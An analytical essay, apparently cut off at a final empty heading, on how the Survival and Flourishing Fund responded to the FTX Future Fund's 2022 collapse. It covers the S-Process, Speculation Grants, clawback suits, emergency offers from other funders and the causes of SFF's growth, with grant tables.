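# The Survival and Flourishing Fund after the Collapse of the FTX Future Fund

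## The two funds before November 2022 and what grantees lost

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects grant applications from charities and research groups, organises their evaluation, and advises a few wealthy donors on which to fund. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who co-founded Skype. Most of the money goes to AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. In November 2022 a much larger fund with similar aims, the FTX Future Fund, shut down when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt. SFF was a small funder at the time. Within weeks it offered quick funding to organisations hurt by the collapse through Speculation Grants, which one person can approve between grant rounds. In 2023 its yearly grant total about doubled, though how much of that growth the collapse caused is disputed.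 One view is that the collapse made SFF the field's second major funder, alongside Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since late 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The other is that SFF replaced little of the lost money and grew for other reasons.

### SFF and the S-Process

SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. BERI had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and co-founder of BERI, set SFF up with Tallinn's support. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund", which is fairly accurate because it runs an evaluation process and donors decide what to do with the results. It does have a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity, from which the holder recommends donations) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation,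 and a company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), develops the software and handles some of the grants. But Tallinn largely decides how big SFF is in any given year.

Grant rounds use the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Each evaluator, or Recommender, states for every application how much the first dollar would be worth and how fast the value of further dollars falls. Software then has the Recommenders allocate money in turn, each giving the next portion to whatever they value most at that point, given what the others have already contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna and Ben have $100,000 each to divide between a research lab and a training course. Anna values the lab's next dollar at 10 − x/20, where x is what the lab already has in thousands of dollars, and never values the course above 4. Ben thinks the lab is worthless and values the course's next dollar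 at 8 − y/25, where y is what the course already has in thousands of dollars. Anna gives everything to the lab, since even her last dollar there is worth 5 to her, and Ben gives everything to the course. The lab gets $100,000 although half the panel would have given it nothing. If Ben came to share Anna's view of the lab, both would start by funding it. Once the lab had $40,000, its next dollar would be worth 8 to Ben, no more than the first dollar for the course, so he would give the rest of his money to the course. The lab would end with $120,000 and the course with $80,000, so the lab would gain only $20,000 from winning over a second evaluator.

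The Funder, the donor whose money is being distributed, draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to defer to each of them on a further dollar. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the Funder and the Recommenders adjust their curves during the round, the Recommenders after discussion with one another. The Funder makes the final decision and may also make grants that the process did not endorse.

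SFF intended the tilt shown in the example. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explained that the design favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over projects that all of them are excited about, so an odd proposal with one champion can do well. The same design disadvantages applicants whom the Recommenders know personally, because a Recommender with a conflict of interest has to stand aside and her share of the money goes elsewhere. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, helped to build the S-Process software and has many friends among the people SFF recruits. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Lightcone's head estimated that around half of the Recommenders were barred from funding it.

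The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2021) expected to distribute $8 million to $12 million in the second of that year's two rounds.

### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund operated on a far larger scale. It was the FTX Foundation's arm for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that it launched in late February 2022 with a plan to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the available money and time. Much of the fund's money went to people in or near that movement.

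The FTX Future Fund's staff regarded 2022 as a year for testing ways to give money away quickly, and they liked regranting best. The fund began by giving discretionary budgets to 21 outsiders, who could recommend grants to people and projects they knew. By April it had more than a hundred regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Staff screened each recommendation mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. They also ran an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants, and made 25 larger grants and investments of their own choosing.

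By mid-June, less than four months after its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It classified 76 of them, worth $20 million, under artificial intelligence.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | about $4M |
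| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

(The amounts are the FTX Future Fund's own, rounded; the AI figures for staff-led grants follow by subtraction.)

AI thus made up 29 per cent of the grants but only 15 per cent of the money, and four in five of the AI grants came through regrantors. The large AI grants included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on top of language models, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for work on alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Many more were small, including $37,500 for one person's safety research and over twenty grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety. The fund put another $34 million into "Effective Altruism", and some of that probably paid for recruitment and infrastructure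 that benefited AI safety.

SFF was tiny compared with the whole Future Fund, but two SFF rounds of the expected 2021 size would have distributed about as much as the Future Fund's $20 million for AI, though SFF's rounds were not all for AI either. The Future Fund had spent that $20 million in only a few months and was still making grants. By 1 September its awards had reached $160 million, according to Kahn.

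### The resignation and the unpaid promises

The people who ran the Future Fund resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had financed them. They said the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had committed to. They gave no total for those commitments and offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity.

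The missing total cannbe worked out from the award figures, because some awards were not paid in full. The fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research publisher, but its director told Kahn that the trustees had turned the money down after their own checks. Other donations were paid in instalments. ProPublica, an American newsroom, had a $5 million grant from a related Bankman-Fried family foundation. It received the first instalment in February 2022 and later learned that those due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold. ProPublica said it would carry on with other resources. The Future Fund had also made more than thirty grants for training and career changes, the smallest of them $1,450, and a researcher who had left a job on the promise of a year's stipend would seldom have had other money to rely on.

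Some organisations lost funding they had hoped for but had not been promised. The fund's staff had written in the summer that regranting should probably continue in some form after its trial, so applicants could reasonably plan on it. Lightcone Infrastructure bought and renovated a hotel in Berkeley as a campus for conferences and researchers. It says FTX encouraged it to expand aggressively but gave it no grants for the campus. After the collapse, Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to about $3 million. Open Philanthropy's later withdrawal contributed to its difficulties, so FTX's collapse does not account for the whole drop. Losses of this sort are not listed in bankruptcy filings and are the hardest to add up.

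### Clawback

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, American law lets its estate recover certain earlier payments for the benefit of creditors, a process known as clawback. The estate can do this by showing that the debtor made the payment with intent to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. It can also show that the debtor was insolvent and received nothing of reasonably equivalent value in return, which is usually true of a donation. The federal rule covers payments made in the two years before the filing. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within that period.

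The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, from February 2026, shows how little a charity's good faith may help. The estate had sued Goodly Labs, a nonprofit working on artificial intelligence, over $500,000 paid in March 2022 and $185,000 paid that October. Goodly replied that the payer, FTX's philanthropic company, was not itself bankrupt, so the money had never belonged to the estate. Judge Karen Owens let the claim proceed because, on the facts alleged, the money had left the bankrupt companies and passed through the philanthropic company to Goodly on the same day, and the donations had served the fraud by improving the reputations of the people committing it. She dismissed a separate claim for unjust enrichment because the estate had alleged nothing to suggest that Goodly knew of the fraud, but she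 left room for an amended version. The order did not decide whether Goodly owed the money.

Most recipients never went to court. In 2024, *FTX Examiner Report*, by Molly, a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team, highlighted the findings of a court-appointed examiner. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. They had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing, starting with the largest, and had concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. It was unclear where they drew that line, and Molly knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received demand letters. The threat to most grantees ended in November 2024, when the deadline for new suits passed. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained that a grantee should be safe if the estate had not sued it by then and it had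 not signed an agreement to extend the deadline. One commenter, a grantee in New Zealand, noted that other countries' laws might allow more time, but thought the risk mostly hypothetical.

The outcome is on record for two AI safety organisations. One, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment, had received $1.25 million. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, regardless of who legally owned it, and set it aside. By 2024 it had returned the grant to the FTX estate, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC called this a particularly straightforward decision because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters ready to fill the gap.

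Lightcone had neither advantage. Its head, Oliver Habryka, explained that all its FTX money had arrived in 2022 and that Lightcone had spent it or committed it in contracts by the time of the collapse. In 2023 he asked both Open Philanthropy and SFF for funds to repay creditors. Open Philanthropy refused. SFF gave Lightcone a grant that barely covered its existing liabilities, without saying whether any of it was for repaying creditors. Habryka left some of the estate's messages unanswered on the advice of lawyers he was interviewing, which he later thought was a mistake. The estate sued on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

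Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, roughly half of what FTX had given it, and spent another 15 per cent of the original sum on lawyers. Tallinn and SFC provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. According to Lightcone, Tallinn would pay only half of what later SFF rounds recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations.

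## The emergency money SFF offered in the winter of 2022–23

When FTX failed, SFF already had a way to pay out grants quickly. Early in 2022 it had chosen about 20 volunteers and given each a budget for approving grants between rounds. It called them Speculation Grantors (now Speculators). Together they could approve about $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, was one of the Speculators. In his blog post *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (20 January 2022), he wrote that Tallinn was letting him direct $200,000 to charities more or less as he saw fit. He gave readers a week to pitch, in as little as a paragraph. He would then commit part of his budget to the charities he liked, provided they applied formally to SFF and no other Speculator funded them first. He did not plan to focus on AI risk, which he thought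 others at SFF covered well, and the first interest he listed was advanced maths and science teaching for schoolchildren. An undated SFF list of 24 Speculation Grants, worth $1,705,000 in all, includes eight for maths, science and programming education. These total $190,000 and are very probably his. The programme had no particular connection with FTX, and it was not mainly about AI, since only about a quarter of the money on the list went to recipients whose names identify them as AI safety projects.

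After the collapse, Tallinn doubled the Speculators' budgets, and SFF invited organisations that had lost FTX money to apply. Critch advertised the programme on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion board, on 3 December 2022, according to the forum's *Survival and Flourishing* page. He said SFF had been getting many emails from organisations that wanted money quickly. He put the Speculators' combined budget at about $10 million, still for about 20 people. Doubling $4 million gives only $8 million, so the budgets had presumably grown a little already.

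The payment schedule stayed the same. For the last round before the collapse, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* set a deadline of 23 August for requests for early money and promised most decisions by 7 September and most payments by 11 October. The *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* set the corresponding dates as 23 January, 7 February and 14 March 2023. Both rounds allowed about two weeks from the deadline for a decision and seven weeks for payment, and limited each Speculator to $200,000 per applicant. SFF thought some payments might take only a week, and a Speculator could act on a request in December. But an organisation that kept to the timetable could wait until mid-March, four months after the bankruptcy. SFF planned to finish distributing the rest of the round's money by the end of May, eleven weeks later.

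### How a Speculation Grant works

An applicant first completes the full application for the next grant round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, states, "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less." Any Speculator can then approve a grant from their own budget without a committee vote, though SFF expects Speculators to tell one another their decisions. SFF pays the grant with Tallinn's money.

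The S-Process later evaluates the same application as part of the round. If the applicant has already received Y dollars and the round recommends a total of Z, SFF recommends a further max(0, Z − Y), so the applicant ends up with the larger of the two sums.

The AI Objectives Institute, a research nonprofit, had received an early grant of $140,000. The grant recommended for it in the first round of 2023 was $492,000, so $352,000 remained to be paid. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy, had received $315,000 early, but the grant recommended for it in that round was only $116,000. GovAI got nothing more and kept the $315,000, which was $199,000 more than the recommended amount.

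When a Speculator approves a grant, the amount is deducted from their budget, which is refilled after the next round by an amount that depends on how that round's Recommenders value the grant. SFF explains this with an imaginary Speculator, Alice, who has $200,000 and approves $50,000 for a "Beta Institute", leaving her with $150,000. When the next round ends, its Recommenders value her grant on a scale where the most valuable dollar of the round counts as $1. Suppose they value Alice's $50,000 at $33,000. Tallinn chooses a total for refilling all the Speculators' budgets, and the software divides it in proportion to the values of their grants. If his total is three times the sum of those values, Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000. If she is also a Recommender in that round, the software leaves out her own opinions when it values her grant. Alice does not own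 any of this money, since her budget is only a spreadsheet entry for the grants she may recommend.

A commenter on Critch's post objected that this rule could reward dangerous bets. The refill for a grant may be large but apparently cannot fall below zero, so a Speculator loses no more on a harmful grant than on a useless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty Speculators approve $100,000 each and Tallinn refills their budgets with $2 million. Nineteen choose sound projects of similar value, and one chooses a project with a 10 per cent chance of looking far better than all the rest combined and a 90 per cent chance of doing serious damage. If her project succeeds, she gets nearly all of the $2 million, so her expected refill is almost $200,000, compared with about $95,000 for each of the others. The commenter added that the others' caution makes the gamble more tempting, because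 she will not have to share the reward with other backers.

Nobody from SFF replied. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on how many grants are competing. With ten grants of $100,000 and a refill of $1 million, the same gamble would be worth about as much as a sound grant. The argument also assumes that Speculators mainly want bigger budgets, but the rules let Alice spend hers on things the S-Process is unlikely to value. SFF also has some protection, because Speculators only recommend grants and Tallinn sets a new refill total each round. SFF warns, too, that a badly evaluated grant can hurt the reputation of the Speculator who recommended it. But its rules mention no deduction for harm, so the formula still has the flaw.

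### Where the early money went

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists eleven early grants totaling $2,170,000, about a fifth of the combined budget that Critch had advertised.

| Recipient | Early grant | Round's recommendation | Left to pay after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church Lab Meiosis Team | $401,000 | $700,000 | $299,000 |
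| FAR AI (Labs) | $380,000 | $1,063,000 | $683,000 |
| GovAI | $315,000 | $116,000 | $0 |
| PIBBSS | $200,000 | $460,000 | $260,000 |
| FAR AI (general support) | $170,000 | $2,028,000 | $1,858,000 |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (AI governance) | $155,000 | $291,000 | $136,000 |
| BERI–CHAI Collaboration | $150,000 | $631,000 | $481,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | $140,000 | $492,000 | $352,000 |
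| Roman Yampolskiy's group, University of Louisville | $115,000 | $274,000 | $159,000 |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $75,000 | $379,000 | $304,000 |
| Topos Institute | $69,000 | $69,000 | $0 |
| Total | $2,170,000 | $6,503,000 | $4,532,000 |

(The last column and the totals follow from SFF's figures. PIBBSS studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems; CHAI is an AI research centre at Berkeley.)

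In ten of the eleven cases, the early grant was an advance on money the round later recommended anyway. Only GovAI got more than its recommendation, so the early grants in the table raised the total these applicants received by $199,000. A commenter on SFF's invitation to FTX grantees had understood that SFF was paying out a larger share of the main round's budget early, without increasing that budget. An advance can still help a charity a great deal if it has salaries to pay in February, but it replaces a lost grant only if the round also recommends more than it otherwise would have.

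The total of early grants may be higher than $2.17 million, because SFF listed only "most" of the round's recommendations and may have left out Speculation Grants to applicants who received no recommendation in the round. Adding the $1,705,000 from the undated list would bring the sum to about $3.9 million. That is still less than two-fifths of the budget, and it almost certainly includes grants made well before the collapse, such as Aaronson's. Speculators did not have to spend their whole budgets and could save part for later rounds. The $10 million was the most they could approve rather than the amount of aid SFF gave.

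It is harder to tell how much of the early money reached organisations that FTX had let down. The best candidate is the AI Objectives Institute, whose grant SFF paid through a charity, the Goodly Institute. The Goodly Institute is apparently the same organisation as Goodly Labs, which the FTX estate later sued. But Goodly had received its FTX money. If the AI Objectives Institute was in trouble that winter, the cause may have been the threat of clawback, or the loss of a donor it hoped would give again, rather than FTX's failure to pay a promised grant.

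Three other organisations in the same round had certainly received FTX money, but none is listed with an early grant. The round recommended $3,247,000 for ARC's evaluations team, $1,733,000 for Lightcone and $358,000 for Ought. Most of ARC's FTX grant was unspent, so it faced no obvious emergency.

Even a complete match between the two funds' grantees would not prove that SFF had rescued anyone. The funds had similar aims and overlapping circles of advisers, so many organisations would have applied to both anyway. Some recipients may have been regular SFF grantees, since Yampolskiy's group and the Topos Institute are also on the undated list. The largest early grant went to biologists studying meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. To show that SFF rescued an applicant, one would need to know what the applicant had been promised, when its money would have run out and what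 it told the Speculator who approved its grant. SFF did not publish this information or the dates of the approvals.

Larger early grants seem to have needed some agreement among Speculators, because one Speculator could approve at most $200,000 for an applicant. Three grants were above that amount. If SFF kept to its limit, at least two Speculators each supported GovAI and FAR AI's Labs, and at least three supported the meiosis team.

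### Other offers to FTX grantees

Other funders had made offers within days of the bankruptcy. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit in the effective altruism movement, was first, on 13 November. *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) invited Future Fund grantees to apply if less than $10,000 would make a substantial difference to them. The form took under ten minutes. The money came from a few individual donors and the organisers, who said they did not have much. They later closed the fund and advised people to try Open Philanthropy, SFF or other funders. According to the EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources* page, an AI safety microgrant round followed on 14 November, with $6,000 in total and up to $2,000 per grant.

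Open Philanthropy's call for applications, on 16 November, was much more important. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022) was open to people and organisations working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. They could apply if FTX's promised funding had fallen through, or if they had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for creditors. Applicants could reuse what they had sent to the Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy put urgent cases first. It did not promise to replace the lost money, and it warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of applications. It would judge them by its usual standard, which it expected to raise, but would give some weight to stability. It also declined to insure grantees against clawback. At the time, Open Philanthropy had paused most new funding commitments for work on the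 long-term future, and the pause lasted until 30 January 2023.

Open Philanthropy later reported $753,162 for the career transitions of individuals who had lost Future Fund grants. This is the clearest figure for emergency aid from any of these funders, because all of it went to people hurt by the collapse. But it excludes Open Philanthropy's grants to organisations, which the funder listed elsewhere among its ordinary grants. SFF's $2.17 million covers only organisations, including many that may have had nothing to do with FTX, so comparing the two figures does not show which funder did more.

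Individuals were also the hardest for SFF to help, because its grants had to go to registered charities or to projects that a charity hosted. A researcher working alone had to find a charity willing to act as a fiscal sponsor, which receives and manages money for someone else's project. According to the EA Forum, SFF had a sister organisation, Survival and Flourishing Projects, for smaller grants to individuals. The emergency offer, however, was for Speculation Grants. The smallest early grant in SFF's 2023 table was $69,000, far more than the Future Fund's typical grant to a student.

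### What became of Speculation Grants

The programme continued after the emergency. By February 2025 it had about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million, both double the December 2022 figures, and the average budget was still around $500,000. The Speculators who have let SFF publish their names include Habryka and Yampolskiy, who have both received SFF money for their own organisations.

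Speed now matters less than it did. An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to guarantee that the next round will consider its application, and Speculators can wait until 14 days after the round's deadline so that they can compare all the applicants before choosing. For a small organisation, the place in the round may be worth more than the grant. Under the rules for early 2023, an applicant who missed the deadline could not get a Speculation Grant, though SFF might still look at the application. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* reversed this rule by allowing anyone who applied after 22 April 2026 to receive a Speculation Grant, even though they were too late for the round.

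## Whether the collapse made SFF grow

Because SFF's early grants were mostly advances, they could make up for lost FTX funding only if the rounds grew, and they did. SFF distributed about $18 million in 2022 and between $30 million and $42 million in 2023, depending on what one counts. Perhaps organisations that FTX had let down sent SFF more and better applications, and SFF's Funders gave more because there was more worth funding. Or perhaps the Funders had become richer or more alarmed about AI, and would have given more even if FTX had survived.

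### How many organisations applied

If grantees stranded by the collapse drove SFF's growth, applications should have jumped in the first round after November 2022. The numbers needed to check this are missing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives an estimate and a total for every round from 2019 to 2024, but no application counts. The few known counts come from people who worked on later rounds.

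Zvi Mowshowitz's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) compares the 2021 and 2024 rounds. He was a Recommender in both. The 2024 round had more than twice as many applications, and he had well over 100 organisations to evaluate. That was several times as many as in 2021, which suggests he had a few dozen then. One of the 2026 Recommenders published a complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), and the head of Survival and Flourishing Corp replied that Recommenders had about 120 proposals in 2025 and about 200 in 2026. Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) puts the 2026 figure at over 200.

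The largest increase between known counts thus came more than three years after FTX failed. Applications also rose a great deal between 2021 and 2024, but other things changed in those years too. SFF began accepting for-profit companies in the second half of 2023, according to its *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023). Speculation Grants were already attracting applicants before the collapse, and in January 2022 Aaronson hoped his blog post would inspire applications that other Speculators and the main round could fund. By 2024, an organisation normally needed at least $10,000 in Speculation Grants to reach the Recommenders, so the later counts leave out weaker applicants whom the 2021 Recommenders would have seen.

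Mowshowitz's comparison has another problem as evidence about FTX. The Future Fund did not exist in 2021, when he "struggled to find worthy applications" (*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, 2025), so it cannot have been drawing good applicants away. If its collapse had only restored the old conditions, 2024 should have looked like 2021. The collapse can explain the better pool of applicants in 2024 only if the Future Fund had started or enlarged organisations that then needed another donor. That is plausible, but Mowshowitz did not mention FTX and pointed instead to the new filter and to organisations' plans to expand. He also suspected that some applicants had learned from his earlier advice that the S-Process rewards large requests, so the sums they asked for are a poor measure of need.

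The only evidence from the weeks after the collapse is Critch's mention, in December 2022, of emails asking for quick money. Some organisations were evidently short of cash and knew about SFF. But Critch did not say how many had written, and some may have already planned to apply in the spring and wanted the money sooner.

### Lightspeed Grants

The best count from 2023 comes from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone launched that June with Tallinn as the main donor. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) described it as a kind of spinoff of SFF, partly meant to give Tallinn and other donors competing ways to distribute their money. The application was supposed to take only an hour or two. Individuals could apply without first finding a charity and request as little as $5,000.

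About five evaluators drew value curves much like those in the S-Process, but the software handled overlaps differently. It first let each evaluator spend a whole budget as if nobody else were giving, then refunded the duplicates. If four evaluators each gave an organisation the same $1,000, each got $750 back to spend on their next choices. The software repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund.

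Lightspeed received about 600 requests, totaling about $150 million at the applicants' default amounts and $350 million at their maximums. One evaluator found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard of earlier SFF rounds, but expected Lightspeed to distribute only $5 million to $10 million. Lightspeed began with a $5 million budget and eventually recommended $9.62 million for more than 90 recipients.

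By the summer of 2023, there were more good applications than money to fund them. That had not been true in 2021, when Mowshowitz thought none of the six Recommenders, deciding alone, would have spent the round's full $9.6 million. Lightspeed's 600 requests cannot replace the figures missing from SFF's own counts, because its short form and open rules would have attracted hundreds of people who could never have applied to SFF. Some of Lightspeed's grants, such as $10,600 for one person's training in alignment, resemble the Future Fund's small awards to individuals. For people who had lost that kind of support, Lightspeed was a closer substitute than SFF's emergency offer.

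### What SFF expected and what it distributed

The financial record is much better. In the table, H1 and H2 are the two halves of a year.

| Round | SFF's estimate | Outcome | Year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | $1–2M | $2.01M | $2.0M |
| 2020-H1 | $0.8–1.5M | $1.82M | |
| 2020-H2 | $2.5–3M | $3.63M | $5.4M |
| 2021-H1 | $9–10M | $9.76M | |
| 2021-H2 | $8–12M | $9.61M | $19.4M |
| 2022-H1 | $5–10M | $8.06M | |
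| 2022-H2 | $8M | $10M | $18.1M |
| 2023-H1 | $10M | $21M | |
| 2023-H2 | $9–21M | $21.29M, including $9.62M from Lightspeed | $42.3M |
| 2024, main round | $5–15M | $19.86M | |
| 2024, AI hardware round | $1–4M | $4.1M | $24.0M |
| 2025 | $10–20M | $34.92M | $34.9M |

(The figures are SFF's, and the yearly totals follow from them. The last four outcomes are amounts SFF expected to distribute. The hardware round funded work on safeguards built into AI chips.)

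Sources give different totals for 2023 because SFF's announcement for the second half of the year combined several kinds of money. The announcement included Lightspeed's grants at Tallinn's request (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Without them, the year's total is $32.7 million. The announcement also included $2.51 million that recipients had already received beyond what the round recommended for them, through Speculation Grants and a $1 million grant Tallinn made independently to Max Tegmark's group at MIT. If that money is also excluded, the second half's total is the $9.16 million that the S-Process itself recommended, and the year's total is about $30 million.

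Leaving out Lightspeed makes sense for measuring SFF as an institution, but it understates the money available to SFF's applicants. The two programmes had similar applicants, and SFF set its grant amounts after Lightspeed's to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. Without Lightspeed, some of its money would presumably have gone through SFF.

### The case that the collapse caused the growth

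The timing fits well with the idea that the collapse made SFF grow. SFF distributed between $8 million and $10 million in each of the four rounds before the collapse, and $21 million in the first round after it. Tallinn also seems to have had money available before FTX failed. In April 2022, seven months before the failure, he published *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, which suggested that SFF's S-Process alone could not handle the amount he might give if the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, held up (Tallinn, 2022). A fund with more money than good applications can grow quickly when established organisations start looking for a new donor. The S-Process also allows this growth because Recommenders learn the total budget only at the very end, as *SFF is very suboptimal* explains.

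The first grants of 2023 give this view some support. ARC's evaluations team, Lightcone and Ought had all belonged to organisations that received FTX money. SFF recommended a total of $5.3 million for them, a quarter of the round. The round exceeded SFF's estimate by $11 million, and these grants were equal to about half of that excess. Lightcone would probably have needed less from SFF if FTX had survived. ARC is a weaker example because it had other supporters, and its evaluations team might have asked SFF for the same amount anyway.

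The forum commenter who expected no increase in the main round's budget was wrong, but SFF had expected none either. It estimated that the round would distribute $10 million, exactly as much as the previous one. It almost certainly made that estimate after the collapse, when it already knew that FTX grantees needed money. The round then came to more than twice as much, probably because of something SFF had not foreseen that winter. The applications may have been better than it expected, or the Funders may have changed their minds in the spring. SFF's estimates also tend to be low. Nine of the twelve rounds in the table exceeded the top of the estimate, some only slightly, and no other round doubled it.

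### The case that SFF would have grown anyway

SFF had grown faster before the collapse. Its yearly total rose by more than 250 per cent from 2020 to 2021, from $5.4 million to $19.4 million, compared with 81 per cent from 2022 to 2023, or 134 per cent with Lightspeed included.

More applicants do not necessarily lead to more grants, either. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many of the same kinds of AI safety projects, was uncertain about its future funding in early 2023. It put on hold about the bottom 40 per cent of the grants that met its standard, according to the discussion of its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. Both funds worked in a field with many stranded grantees, but SFF had a donor willing to pay for a larger round. SFF and Lightspeed recommended $762,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund later that year. More applications could therefore have caused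 SFF's growth only if Tallinn agreed to fund more grants, so explaining the growth also requires explaining why he agreed.

Jaan Tallinn's wealth and giving pledge are one possible explanation for SFF's growth. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020) committed him to give, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price.

| Year | Lowest ether price | Pledged minimum | Tallinn's donations |
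|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42M | $51M |

(The 2023 and 2024 figures are from Tallinn (2024), *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, and Tallinn (2025), *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. His donations include grants outside SFF.)

The pledge explains little of the jump in 2023. Tallinn had given $22 million in 2021, so he could have met the 2023 minimum by giving only $1.8 million more than that. He exceeded the minimum by $20 million. A rising ether price could not have raised the minimum during the year, because it was based on the year's lowest price, which can only stay the same or fall as the year goes on. The pledge may matter more for 2024, when the minimum reached $42 million. But SFF's total fell that year while Tallinn's donations rose, and even if he had paid for all of SFF's grants,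 they would have made up less than half of his giving. Greater wealth could still be a cause, since the pledge set only a minimum and he gave well above it in all three years. For the same reason, the formula doesn't show how much he could afford to give.

Another possible source of the extra money is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, which joined Tallinn as a Funder in the first half of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not break down that round's grants by Funder. In the second half, the institute made four grants totaling $1.55 million. It would have had to give about seven times that much in the first half to account for the whole $11 million overshoot. The institute probably helped, but most of the increase must have come from Tallinn unless the institute cut its giving drastically between the two rounds.

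The effects of alarm about AI are harder to separate from those of the collapse. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so almost any figure that rose after one event also rose after the other. By June 2023, Habryka was citing a recent increase in interest in existential risks from AI as a reason to give donors a new way to fund projects. One person who replied thought a central fundraising effort could raise at least $10 million from new donors. Yet few new donors seem to have come to SFF, and by 2025 Tallinn was its only Funder again. If alarm made SFF grow, it did so mostly by persuading Tallinn, who had already funded AI safety for years, to give more.

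It may also have influenced the Recommenders. Mowshowitz wrote that in 2021 he had felt comfortable leaving money for a later year if he saw nothing good enough to fund. By 2024 he thought advanced AI might arrive so soon that donors should spend much more aggressively. A panel that thinks this way will recommend more funding even for the same applications. But his account concerns 2024, and the Recommenders who doubled the round in early 2023 left no comparable explanation.

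The collapse is thus a good explanation for part of the first round of 2023, when organisations needed new donors at once, but it explains less of what came later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reported recommendations $14.3 million above the top of its estimate. About $10 million of that excess reflected a decision about whose judgment to fund, made two and a half years after FTX failed. Three Recommenders on a track meant to give more weight to freedom recommended $14 million, when SFF had expected them to recommend at most $4 million.

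By then SFF also had far more applicants than it could satisfy. In April 2025, Tallinn called its money "ridiculously contested". SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) showed how the fund's Recommenders would have allocated another $5 million or $15 million. With the larger sum, they would have given another $1.21 million to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

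### How much of the Future Fund's giving SFF could replace

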